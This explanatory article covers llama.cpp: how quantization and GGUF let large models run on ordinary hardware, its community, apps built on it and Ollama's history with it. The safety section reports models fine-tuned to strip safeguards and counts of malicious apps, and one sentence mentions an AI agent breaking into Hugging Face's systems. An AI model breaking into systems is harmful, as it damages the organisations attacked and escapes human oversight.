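# The influence of llama.cpp on local AI, and the software that competes with it

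## What is llama.cpp, and how does it run large models on ordinary computers?

llama.cpp is a free, open-source program, written in C and C++, that runs large language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released it in March 2023. It works with open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Programmers call software of this kind a runtime, or inference engine: it loads a model's weights and computes the model's output. People who run a model on hardware they control, instead of through a company's online service, are doing local inference, and llama.cpp is one of the main tools they do it with. In August 2026 the official llama.cpp website showed 123,500 stars, or user bookmarks, for the project on the code-hosting site GitHub.

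The program takes its name from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. But Meta's code for running the models required Nvidia hardware and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. Gerganov had already written ggml, a library of numerical operations, and had used it to run OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on everyday processors. On 10 March 2023 he published llama.cpp, which used ggml to run LLaMA. In the README, he gave the goal as running the model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, and warned that the code "was hacked in an evening" and might not work.

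Willison ran the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on a laptop one night and the 13-billion-weight version the next morning. The amount of room a model takes up helps explain why this surprised people and why it was possible.

### Quantization

Meta published LLaMA's weights as 16-bit numbers, two bytes each. The smallest model has about 6.7 billion weights, so it needs about 13.5 GB of memory, leaving little for anything else on a 16 GB laptop. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error.

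Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's oldest and simplest formats, works on blocks of 32 weights. For each block, the program finds the weight furthest from zero and divides it by −8 to get a scale, *d*. It then rounds each weight to a whole multiple of *d*, from −8*d* to 7*d*. There are sixteen such multiples, so each weight can be stored in four bits. To use a weight later, the program computes *d* × (*q* − 8), where *q* is the stored integer between 0 and 15.

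If the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.16, the scale is 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 rounds to two steps, or 0.04. If the furthest weight were −0.80, the scale would be 0.10 and 0.047 would round to zero. The blocks are small so that an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 31 other weights in its block.

The storage is easy to add up. Thirty-two 4-bit integers fill 16 bytes and the scale takes 2 more, so a block occupies 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate 6.7 billion weights take about 3.8 GB. (Real files come out slightly larger, because llama.cpp keeps the model's output matrix at a higher precision.)

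The developers have since added more elaborate formats, and llama.cpp now offers a range from 1.5 to 8 bits. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) describes the "K-quants", in which each large block contains smaller ones with their own scale and offset, and the layers that matter most keep more bits. The "IQ" formats replace weights with references to a codebook, which is a table of typical values. Benazir and Lin found that on Apple's chips, codebook formats slowed text generation considerably, and a 2-bit model could run faster than a smaller, 1-bit one.

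### Why memory bandwidth sets the speed

Besides fitting into memory, the model has to answer at a tolerable speed. A runtime works in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt, processing many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the one before.

Decode makes very lopsided demands on a computer. In a conventional model nearly every weight takes part in producing every token, and a processor's own fast caches are far too small to hold gigabytes of weights. So the machine has to fetch the whole model from memory again for each token, and then does very little arithmetic with each weight it has fetched. That gives a simple ceiling:

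tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, used memory bandwidth to explain llama.cpp's unexpected speed in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, has roughly 200 times the computing power of a MacBook's M2 but only about 20 times the memory bandwidth. For one person generating one answer, the laptop should therefore be only about 20 times slower, which is still usable.

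Apple's M4 Max, for example, has a bandwidth of 546 GB per second. *Day 08* (oblivionis, 2026), a post on the Taiwanese site iThome, collects results for Llama 2 7B, the 2023 successor to Meta's small model, in three formats. Each ceiling below is 546 divided by the file size in GB.

| Format | File size (GB) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 3.83 | 142.6 | 83.06 | 58% |
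| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 7.16 | 76.3 | 54.05 | 71% |
| F16 (16-bit) | 13.48 | 40.5 | 31.64 | 78% |

These speeds come from the project's own benchmark thread, *Performance of llama.cpp on Apple Silicon M-series*, where contributors all run a build from 13 November 2023 so that they compare chips and not software versions. Later builds are faster; oblivionis notes that a re-run on an M2 Ultra gained about 15%.

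The Q4_0 file is 3.5 times smaller than the 16-bit one, yet it ran only 2.6 times faster, because part of the time spent on each token does not depend on file size. From the smallest file to the largest, the three formats took 12.0, 18.5 and 31.6 milliseconds per token. These times fit almost exactly a fixed 4 milliseconds or so plus about 2 milliseconds per gigabyte of weights. The fixed time is a seventh of the total at 16 bits and more than a third at Q4_0. Some of it is presumably the overhead of starting each operation on the graphics processor, and some is the work of turning packed 4-bit integers back into usable numbers, though three measurements are too few to show how much each contributes. Benazir and Lin, who profiled llama.cpp on three Apple machines, found that at low bit widths this unpacking took so much computation that arithmetic limited speed more than bandwidth did.

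The ceiling predicts differences between machines fairly well, although it only sets an upper limit on each machine's speed. In Apple's tests with its own runtime, MLX, the M5 chip, which has 28% more bandwidth than the M4, wrote text 19 to 27% faster. Its lead in prefill was much bigger. The first token arrived in less than a third of the time, because prefill depends mostly on computing speed and the M5 has new circuits for matrix arithmetic. In the M4 Max results, prefill with the Q4_0 file ran at 886 tokens per second, six times the decode ceiling, because a single reading of the weights served hundreds of prompt tokens.

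Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* is a more recent check that uses current models. In its tests, the M4 Max decoded faster than Nvidia's GB10 and AMD's Strix Halo, which both have about half its memory bandwidth.

Developers can also get around the ceiling by reading fewer bytes per token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba, has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so it needs the memory of a large model but decodes at closer to the speed of a small one. Speculative decoding can also reduce the bytes read per token. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass over its weights. llama.cpp supports all the mainstream versions of this technique, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face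 team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). Long conversations increase the bytes read per token, because the runtime must also read back the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

### GGUF: one file per model

Researchers usually publish a model as a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table used to split text into tokens) and a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Since August 2023, llama.cpp has used GGUF, a format that packs all of this into one file. A user downloads the file, loads it in llama.cpp and starts typing.

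A GGUF file starts with a list of named settings, such as the model's architecture, number of layers, vocabulary and chat template. A directory then gives the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights, and the weights follow. Each block can have its own number format, so one file can mix precisions. The weights are stored in a layout the program can use directly, so the operating system can map the file into memory without converting it. llama.cpp's older formats stored settings as a sequence of unnamed numbers, and existing files stopped working whenever the developers added a setting. With GGUF, they can add a named setting and old files still load.

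The file names the model's architecture but does not contain the code to run it, so llama.cpp must already include code for that architecture. EconoTimes puts the number of supported variants above 150, and the list has to keep growing. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) reports that version 1.1.1, of 4 December 2026, added support for Qwen4-35B-A3B and Amazon's Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights.

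Someone also has to convert each model into GGUF, and conversion can go wrong without anyone noticing. The same release fixed a fault that had silently corrupted some of the weights when users converted GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and Local Model Watch advised those users to convert it again. Files with the same format label can also differ, as oblivionis found by comparing two downloads of one model, both labelled Q4_K_M.

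### Hardware, and models too big for the graphics card

Gerganov wrote the first version with a MacBook in mind, and Apple's chips remain a priority, but llama.cpp now supports many other kinds of hardware. Its developers have written code for the special instructions of Arm and x86 processors, and for graphics cards from Nvidia (through CUDA), AMD (through HIP) and the Chinese maker Moore Threads (through MUSA). Many other graphics cards work through Vulkan, a graphics standard that most manufacturers support. Each of these is a separate "backend" that connects ggml's operations to one kind of hardware, and an application can load the backend it needs when it starts. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel all help with hardware support.

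llama.cpp can also divide one model between a graphics card and the computer's main memory. This matters because consumer cards have fast memory but not much of it. A language model is a stack of layers. The user chooses how many go on the card, and the main processor computes the others from ordinary memory. Only the intermediate result crosses between them, which for Llama 3.3 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers per token.

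The bandwidth rule gives an upper limit on the speed of a model split between a graphics card and main memory. A 70-billion-weight model at 4.5 bits per weight takes up about 40 GB, while an Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory that runs at 1,008 GB per second. If half the model is on the card and the desktop's main memory runs at 80 GB per second, each token needs at least 20 milliseconds for the card's half and 250 for the other. The desktop can then generate at most just under 4 tokens per second, compared with 2 without the card. Splitting lets the card speed up a model too large to fit on it, but main memory still accounts for over 90% of the time.

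Apple's machines avoid the split because their main and graphics processors share one pool of memory. Benazir and Lin priced a Mac Studio with 192 GB of memory at $6,599, and a workstation with two Nvidia RTX A6000 cards, which have 96 GB in total, at $11,658. They found that the Mac could run a heavily quantized Llama model with 405 billion weights at an acceptable speed, and judged this impossible on the consumer graphics cards of the time.

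### Who maintains it

In 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support work on ggml and llama.cpp. On 20 February 2026 its team joined Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models. The announcement, as Willison quotes it, lists two joint objectives. The first is nearly "single-click" integration with Transformers, the Hugging Face library in which most developers of new models first define their architectures. This would reduce the work of reimplementing each architecture for llama.cpp. The second is better packaging for casual users, which the team had mostly left to apps such as Ollama and LM Studio. Willison was optimistic about the move and thought Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

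In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, llama.cpp's new home, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, writes Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal is a worry for llama.cpp because much of its appeal is that it runs well on chips Nvidia does not make. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other chip suppliers, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

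The llama.cpp team has begun to treat it as software that other people's products depend on. As late as August 2026, its releases carried running build numbers such as b10488, from which app developers could not tell whether an update would break anything. Bevenius (2026) announced the first numbered major version in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* on 13 November 2026. EconoTimes reports that both llama.cpp and ggml will now raise their major version number whenever a change to their interfaces is incompatible with existing applications, whether it affects source code or compiled programs. The notes to ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* also list the removal of outdated functions from ggml's public interface.

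The rule seems to have limits. Three weeks later, version 1.1.1 renamed functions that some developers use to run decision models. Local Model Watch classed this as a breaking change, but the major version number stayed at 1. The functions belong to a separate extensions file, llama-ext.h.

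## What did llama.cpp change for r/LocalLLaMA and for people who fine-tune models at home?

r/LocalLLaMA is a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It grew out of the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, when enthusiasts worked out how to run the model at home, according to *AI Reddit*, a hobbyist's guide to such forums. For the main study of the forum, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected posts from 10 March 2023, the day Gerganov published llama.cpp, to the end of January 2025. After removing bots and deleted items, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. The forum has passed 500,000 members, according to an undated news item, *rlocalllama hits 500k users launches discord for the serious crowd*.

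Members of r/LocalLLaMA test new models, compare quantized versions, report faults and show off hardware. *ai signal may 12 2026* (2026) lists a post from a member who used llama.cpp to run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at more than 80 tokens per second on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and another from a member who built a machine around Optane, a type of memory that Intel no longer makes. *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), a small count of discussions from May 2026, found that members were most frustrated by the difficulty of fitting the 27-billion-weight models they consider clever enough into 16 GB of memory. At 4.5 bits per weight, such a model takes up about 15 GB, which leaves almost no room for the conversation.

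Lee and colleagues read 134 of the forum's threads closely and found that members often finish each other's work. Someone shares something useful but incomplete, other members point out what it lacks, and one of them supplies it. When a member tested how much quantization harmed a model, for example, others added their own results at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. When updates to llama.cpp kept breaking people's setups, an experienced member made a more stable variant, KoboldCpp, and many others pressed for the move to GGUF. The researchers chose threads with many comments, so their sample probably under-represents quiet, routine use. The forum's judgements have some influence outside it. The researchers cite a 2023 post in which Karpathy named the r/LocalLLaMA comments section as one of only two evaluations of language models he trusted.

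### Training at home

llama.cpp contributed very little to the training of hobbyist models. Someone who wants a model to write in a certain style usually starts from a published model and trains it further on a set of examples. Training every weight in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's records. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 128 GB, far more than any gaming card has.

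Hobbyists mostly use LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Where the original model uses a weight matrix *W*, the fine-tuned one uses

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor and *A* and *B* are two long, thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At a typical setting, a "rank" of 16, *A* and *B* hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington published in 2023, also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits during training, and this brings an 8-billion-weight model within reach of a gaming card. Axolotl, a program that runs the whole process from a settings file, and Unsloth, whose rewritten graphics-card code saves time and memory, later made both methods easier to use.

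People who owned a large enough Nvidia card could also run their fine-tunes without llama.cpp, using Hugging Face's Transformers library, a 4-bit format called GPTQ, and soon ExLlama, a fast runtime for Nvidia cards. llama.cpp mattered most to people with a MacBook, an AMD card, no graphics card, or a card with too little memory for the model they wanted. *A Brief History of Local Llamas*, a retrospective by a reader of the forum, says most enthusiasts had to rent graphics cards online until GGUF let them split a model between the graphics card's memory and the computer's main memory. The feature its author valued was part of llama.cpp itself, which could split models this way before the GGUF file format existed.

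### From a fine-tune to a download

Suppose a hobbyist has trained a LoRA for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The training program saves an adapter, a file of perhaps 100 MB that contains only the *A* and *B* matrices. A script then merges the adapter into the original model by computing *W* + *s* × *B* × *A* for every matrix, and saves a complete model of about 16 GB. llama.cpp can load an adapter separately, but a merged model is simpler to share.

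A conversion script from the llama.cpp project then reads the merged model's folder, renames the weights to match llama.cpp's code, and writes everything into one 16-bit GGUF file. Another llama.cpp program produces the smaller versions from this file. For this model, they are about 8.5 GB at 8 bits, 4.9 GB in the most popular 4-bit format, and 3.2 GB in a 2-bit one. The hobbyist uploads them all to Hugging Face, and each user downloads the largest that fits in memory with some room to spare. People who would rather not install anything can use GGUF My Repo, an online converter run by Gerganov's team. *GGUF*, a summary of Hugging Face's documentation, lists more than 20 available quantization types.

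Only the training needs an expensive graphics card. An ordinary processor can convert and quantize a model of this size in minutes, so someone other than the person who trained it can package it. Lee and colleagues describe how members of r/LocalLLaMA divided the work on WizardVicunaLM. One member posted this fine-tune and its method, but could not afford to train larger versions and offered no quantized ones. Commenters asked for other sizes. Several members then donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in a range of quantized formats.

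### The people who make the files

In 2023 one volunteer, known as TheBloke, did most of this packaging. *A Brief History of Local Llamas* calls TheBloke the de facto source of ready-made quantized models. TheBloke stopped uploading early in 2024, and others took over, including a volunteer called Bartowski and the company behind Unsloth. Some now work on a very large scale. The account mradermacher takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussion threads with users, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), and a student in Cyprus has published more than 26,000 models.

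Model developers make few of the GGUF conversions of their own models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Hugging Face hosted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, of which the Qwen team had made 54. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of all downloads on its site had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. It concluded that the individuals and small groups who quantize and adapt models now influence what ordinary users can run.

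The number of GGUF models on Hugging Face is growing quickly. On 10 May 2026, Delangue (2026), the company's chief executive, counted 176,000 public ones. People had added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. The AI Wire reports 464% growth in seven months for repositories that declare GGUF as their library. Delangue's monthly numbers imply a rise of only about a fifth between January and early May, so most of the 464% probably comes from people changing how they label their files.

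These totals also count the same model many times. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how quantization affects small models, tested 27 models and found 216 versions of them to test, an average of eight each.

A good quantized file can still determine whether a computer can run a model. In May 2026, the most capable open-weight model that ran on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory was DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a GGUF file that the programmer known as antirez had compressed to about 2 bits for many of its weights. It scored 47 on a general index of model ability, compared with 10 for the best model that ran in the same amount of memory two years earlier, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). Most of the improvement is due to the labs that trained the models, but DeepSeek V4 Flash would not have fitted in the laptop's memory without this volunteer's file.

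### Why new models often misbehave at first

On r/LocalLLaMA, the first reports about a new model often contradict each other. Gerganov gave an explanation in a March 2026 comment that Willison quoted. He was writing about coding agents, in which a program called a harness passes tasks to the model and carries out the commands it writes. He thought most of the trouble came from the harness, the chat template and the way programs assemble the prompt, and some from bugs in the runtime. The components between a user's request and the result are fragile, and different people develop them. He warned users that what they were seeing was "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way".

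When a lab releases a model with a new architecture, a llama.cpp contributor rewrites the lab's code in C++, a volunteer converts and quantizes the weights, and an app's developer decides how to format the user's messages for the model. A mistake at any of these stages rarely stops the program, but it usually makes the model write worse text. For example, if an app leaves out the marker that ends the user's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

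Damage from quantization can be just as hard to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Someone skimming the output would see fluent text with a good vocabulary.

Users then tend to blame the model, according to *local llms are ready for real work*, a newsletter about the forum. In one thread it describes, a commenter warned that the files on offer might fail depending on how the user had compiled llama.cpp. Gerganov's experience suggests that a careful setup helps a great deal, so a bad first week is weak evidence of how good a model is. In June 2026 he wrote that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small coding jobs, with a harness from which he had removed nearly everything.

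Forum members find many of these faults, but fixing them takes developers' time. One llama.cpp developer complained on the forum that the project was "chronically understaffed" while plenty of people worked on training models. Lee and colleagues argue that labs should make sure a new model works with the community's tools on the day they release it.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

The main safety objection to local AI is that developers lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. A company that runs a model as an online service can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and that the technical defences against this are still immature.

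10a Labs tried to count the models that people had altered to refuse less. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed repackagings of them. New originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. mradermacher accounted for 36% of the repackagings. According to 10a Labs, the earlier study *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had identified 11,000 such models by another method. All these totals are rough. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy. It also counted GGUF together with four other formats, so GGUF's share is unknown.

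Repackaging makes these models very hard to remove. Other people have published 73 repackaged versions of Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, a model commissioned by the company Venice.ai, and deleting the original would leave them all in place.

Badly configured servers are another risk, mainly to the people who run them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year for computers running Ollama, an app that downloads models and runs them with llama.cpp. On the last day, 13 February 2026, they found 16,059 that accepted requests from anyone, up from 10,473 a year earlier. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, a quarter of them on only one day. They also cite industry scans that reported more than 175,000. A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power for free and may be able to delete its models.

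By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But it has no password, and its official Docker package and many online tutorials open it to the network. The five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, so much of the problem is with rented machines rather than home computers. The weakness is in how Ollama is set up and has little to do with how llama.cpp runs models.

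Members of r/LocalLLaMA see the lack of outside control as a benefit. The members Lee and colleagues studied wanted to keep code and personal data away from companies, and one who used a model in therapy had to run it locally to protect patients' privacy. Others had seen an online model change without notice and break their work. They thought people with bad intentions would exist whatever models were available, and that restrictions would push downloads toward less trustworthy sites. Avoiding refusals was a fairly minor theme. The researchers tagged 34 passages about censorship and 42 about role-play, compared with 129 about privacy and 284 about tinkering.

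Researchers want models they control partly because access to the weights lets people outside the big labs examine a model's internal workings and test its safeguards more thoroughly. Refusals can also hinder defensive security work. The AI Wire reports that when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, closed models refused to analyse the attack code, and the company's team finished the analysis with a quantized open-weight model on its own servers.

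Many individuals, though, give up a lot of convenience and quality for privacy. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, describes buying two used graphics cards for £1,500, partly to study jihadist propaganda without sending it to a company. Two years later he called the effort "a bit of a failure". The best model he could run at a decent speed could handle perhaps 70% of the tasks he gave to agents, but he could not always tell in advance which ones. He now uses a much larger open-weight model, hosted in a data centre, for almost everything.

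llama.cpp's share of the responsibility is that it let more people run the models. The weights would be public without it, as LLaMA's already were. 10a Labs offers some evidence that this wider access matters. The number of new apps built on models with fewer refusals rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before the surge in the models themselves, while Ollama was becoming easier to use, and 43% of the apps mention Ollama in their instructions. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the 1,643 apps as explicitly malicious.

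The timing is only suggestive, because 10a Labs did not compare these apps with ordinary AI apps, which may have multiplied just as fast. Most also seem to have few users, since they average about seven GitHub stars.

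## Which apps and companies rely on llama.cpp, and which on-device AI does not?

Many people who use llama.cpp know it only as part of another program. A developer can compile llama.cpp into an app, or ship the app with llama.cpp's server program, llama-server, and have the app send requests to it. The server accepts requests in the format OpenAI uses for its online models, so a developer can often switch an existing program to a local model by changing the address it contacts.

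### Apps that contain llama.cpp

The README of llama.cpp lists apps whose makers state that they depend on it. One of the best known is LM Studio, a desktop app for finding models and chatting with them. According to its documentation, it runs models with llama.cpp on Mac, Windows and Linux, and can also use Apple's MLX on recent Macs. Jan is an open-source chat app. Its *Local AI Engine (llama.cpp)* describes a settings page where users can check their version of llama.cpp, update it when a new model needs a newer one, and pick the build that suits their graphics card.

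KoboldCpp, the variant that came out of r/LocalLLaMA, builds on llama.cpp and adds image generation, speech recognition and tools for writing interactive stories, according to FreeBSD's package description. As of December 2024, Nomic's GPT4All offered a Python client built around llama.cpp.

Developers who build on llama.cpp have to keep up with its changes. Mozilla.ai makes llamafile, which can pack a model and a runtime into one file that runs on most computers. *llamafile v0.10.5* explains that llamafile can run only the models that its embedded copy of llama.cpp supports, and that updating this copy is the real bottleneck. For that release, the developers updated it three times in two weeks, with an AI agent drafting the changes.

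llama.cpp's own developers long left packaging to others, but they now make apps too. ggml-org's *LlamaBarn* is a 12 MB program that sits in a Mac's menu bar, offers a catalogue of models and loads one when another app asks for it. The project also opened a website, llama.cpp's *llama.app*, where new users can copy a single installation command.

The Windows app, Llama, was made by the Hugging Face and llama.cpp teams, according to *Run local models in your .NET apps with Llama on Windows* (Quintanilla, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's developer blog. The app lists models and shows which versions fit the computer's memory. When a user picks one, the app downloads it, starts a llama.cpp server and unloads the model after five idle minutes. The guide, written by a Microsoft programme manager, then shows how to call that server from a program in C#, Microsoft's main programming language. So Microsoft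 is recommending llama.cpp to its developers, though users still have to install the app themselves.

### Ollama and the credit it gave

Ollama has the most complicated history with llama.cpp. Its founders, Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang, had earlier built Kitematic, a graphical interface for Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any machine. They launched Ollama in 2023 with a similar idea. The user types one command, and Ollama downloads a model, chooses its settings and starts it. In its early years, Ollama used llama.cpp to run the models.

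llama.cpp's MIT licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, including in commercial products. Its main condition is that the copyright notice "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Early in 2024, a user complained on GitHub that Ollama's ready-to-run downloads left the notice out. The maintainers did not reply for more than 400 days, according to Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a blog post that sets out the critics' case in full.

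Programmers argued about the complaint on the forum Hacker News in May 2025. Ollama's public source code did contain llama.cpp's licence, so the dispute was over the compiled program that most people download. Some commenters thought the licence did not clearly cover compiled programs, and pointed out that no court had ruled on the question and that many small projects leave out licence notices. Others replied that a compiled program is plainly a copy, and that companies routinely include a text file of notices with their software. The programmer antirez, who later compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash to fit on a laptop, thought Gerganov deserved more credit but saw no serious licensing problem.

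The critics seem to have the better reading of the licence. But the omission was common and easy to fix, and one commenter suspected that people singled out Ollama because it had not given llama.cpp ordinary public credit. According to Sleeping Robots, another user asked for an acknowledgement in April 2024, and Chiang eventually added one line near the bottom of Ollama's README naming llama.cpp and its founder, Gerganov. Ollama's team answered that it spent a lot of time fixing and patching llama.cpp for its users and planned to move to other engines.

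### Ollama's own engine, and its return to llama.cpp

On 15 May 2025 Ollama announced its own engine and acknowledged that it had until then relied on llama.cpp to support models (Ollama, 2025). It kept ggml but wrote its own code on top of it for each model's architecture.

Ollama said it built its own engine to support models that read images as well as text. Such a model has an encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a text model, which processes those lists as if they were words. llama.cpp ran the two parts separately, and Ollama found that the code connecting them could break when someone added a new model. A large image can also be too long to process in one batch, and splitting it in the wrong place makes the answers worse. Ollama's engine kept each model's code self-contained, so a change for one could not break another. In *Ollama's new engine for multimodal models*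 (LorenDB, 2025), a Hacker News thread on the announcement, Willison thought it made sense for Ollama to control its own engine, and noted that llama.cpp had just gained stable support for images.

A researcher who had talked to Ollama's staff at a conference gave a second reason in an August 2025 discussion on Hacker News. Ollama had to update llama.cpp whenever it wanted to support a new model, and the updates sometimes broke older models that its business partners relied on. The account is second-hand, but it fits the complaints on r/LocalLLaMA about breaking updates.

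Ollama's own engine had performance problems. When OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, Gerganov examined Ollama's changes to ggml, called part of them "really inefficient" and expected poor performance. Sleeping Robots cites user tests in which llama.cpp generated 161 tokens per second and Ollama 89 with the same model and hardware. Ollama also never fully stopped using llama.cpp, which continued to run the models that Ollama's engine did not support. A change that Ollama's developers made in December 2025 still let users switch back to the older llama.cpp code.

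A commenter in the August 2025 discussion asked why Ollama did not simply start llama-server in the background and forward requests to it, which Ollama now does. In May 2026 it published a test version that would "directly support llama.cpp instead of building on top of GGML", according to the release note quoted in PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (2026). Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced the finished version on 5 June and reported speeds up to 20% higher on Nvidia hardware, support for more GGUF models, and wider support for AMD and Intel graphics. Ollama also thanked Gerganov and llama.cpp's maintainers by name.

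Independent evidence confirms the change. According to Gentoo's *ollama 0.30.10.ebuild*, a script for building the program on Linux, Ollama 0.30 compiles llama-server from the original llama.cpp code, at a version Ollama has fixed. Fixing the version lets Ollama test an update before passing it on, which should reduce the breakages its partners had complained about. In *On Ollama, a model's memory type and its runner decide how much*, Freeman (2026) tested 15 models on an Apple laptop with Ollama 0.34. The 13 GGUF models all ran on llama-server, and the other two ran on Ollama's MLX engine.

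Ollama has kept updating llama.cpp since then, most recently in November, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). But some new models now come to its MLX engine first. For example, Inkling 2 Mini, added on 21 November, initially ran only on Apple's chips.

### The case for and against Ollama

Sleeping Robots wrote before version 0.30, so its complaints about speed and missing models are partly out of date. Its other complaints are about how Ollama presents and stores models. In January 2025, for example, Ollama listed several smaller models as "DeepSeek-R1". A user who typed the basic command got an 8-billion-weight model derived from Qwen, while the real R1 has 671 billion weights. Many people thought they were running R1 at home and wondered why it performed so badly.

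Ollama also stores downloaded models under coded filenames, so other apps cannot easily open them, and a user who switches apps may have to download tens of gigabytes again. The critics also object that the company released its desktop app in July 2025 but did not publish the source code until four months later, and that it added paid cloud models to a tool people had chosen for privacy.

Ollama's defenders mostly answer that it was easy to use when llama.cpp was not. In a 2026 Hacker News discussion of the blog post, several people recalled thinking llama.cpp was a library for C++ programmers, partly because of its name. One had avoided it for that reason. Another, with an older Intel Mac, found that the alternatives were slow or failed, while Ollama worked without trouble. Others had found llama.cpp easier to set up, especially on AMD cards.

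llama.cpp's developers have in effect conceded some of this. In December 2025 they let llama-server load, unload and switch between models without restarting, and Hugging Face's *New in llama.cpp* (2025) explains that users had often asked for model management like Ollama's. With this feature and the new Mac and Windows apps, newcomers have much less need of Ollama than they did in 2023. Its early contribution was real, and it could have given llama.cpp prominent credit at almost no cost.

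Investors value Ollama's ease of use. On 9 July 2026 the company announced that it had raised $65 million, bringing its total to $88 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026). It claimed that 8.9 million developers used its software each month, twice as many as in January, and that it had nearly a million new installations a week. It had 14 employees, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. Ollama earns money from its cloud service, which runs models too large for most people's computers and costs up to $100 a month. Morgan told critics that the free desktop app had not changed.

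### How many people does llama.cpp reach?

No public figure shows how many people run llama.cpp. Ollama reports 8.9 million developers, but some of them may use its cloud or its MLX engine instead. That figure also leaves out people who use only LM Studio, Jan or llama.cpp itself. Adding up the apps' totals would count many people more than once, since many use several apps. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had tried several and ended up with three copies of the same model in separate folders.

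GitHub stars are a weaker measure of use. llama.cpp has more than 120,000, but people can star a project without ever running it, and most people who use llama.cpp through LM Studio have no reason to visit llama.cpp's GitHub page.

Download counts come closer to measuring actual use, but they can overstate or understate it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight models on Hugging Face, which counts every request for a model file as a download. Bots and automated software tests request the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines may count as one download.

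Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three-quarters of the downloads. These models fit on an ordinary laptop, but automated tests inflate their download counts the most, so the figure doesn't show that most downloads were for local use. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends are sound because downloads closely match other evidence of which models people use, though that evidence doesn't show which runtime people use.

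Users of apps that include their own copy of llama.cpp are the hardest to count. RecurseChat, a chat app for Macs, includes a llama.cpp engine that its developers update through Apple's App Store, so its users don't add to llama.cpp's own download figures. The total number of llama.cpp users is probably in the millions, based mainly on Ollama's claim, but nobody can give a precise figure.

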